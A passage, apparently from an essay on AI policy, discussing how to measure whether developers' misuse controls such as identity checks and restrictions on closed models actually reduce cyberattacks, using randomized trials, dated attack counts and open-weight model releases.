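Unlike drug researchers, AI developers could also test their controls with a randomized experiment. A company could apply a new identity check first to a random half of its low-risk accounts, then compare abuse in the two groups. This would show how much the check reduces misuse among the accounts it covers and how many honest customers it drives away. Suspected attackers should face the check immediately, so the results would apply mainly to casual users.

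The third measure is the number of attacks before and after a dated restriction, but a simple count is not enough. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to that summer's record number of software fixes. In November, Martin reported that the NCSC had found a marked rise since September. An automated hacking tool called Artex had also become popular with attackers, so a restriction introduced that autumn could have looked like a failure even if it had prevented many attacks.

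The June shutdown is also a poor test because it lasted less than three weeks and affected defenders as well as attackers. Releases of open-weight models may be more informative. If restrictions on closed models had been preventing a particular kind of attack, it should become more common once an open model can be used for it, while the frequency of attacks that were already possible should change much less. To test this, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used and whether it came from the developer, a reseller or a free download.
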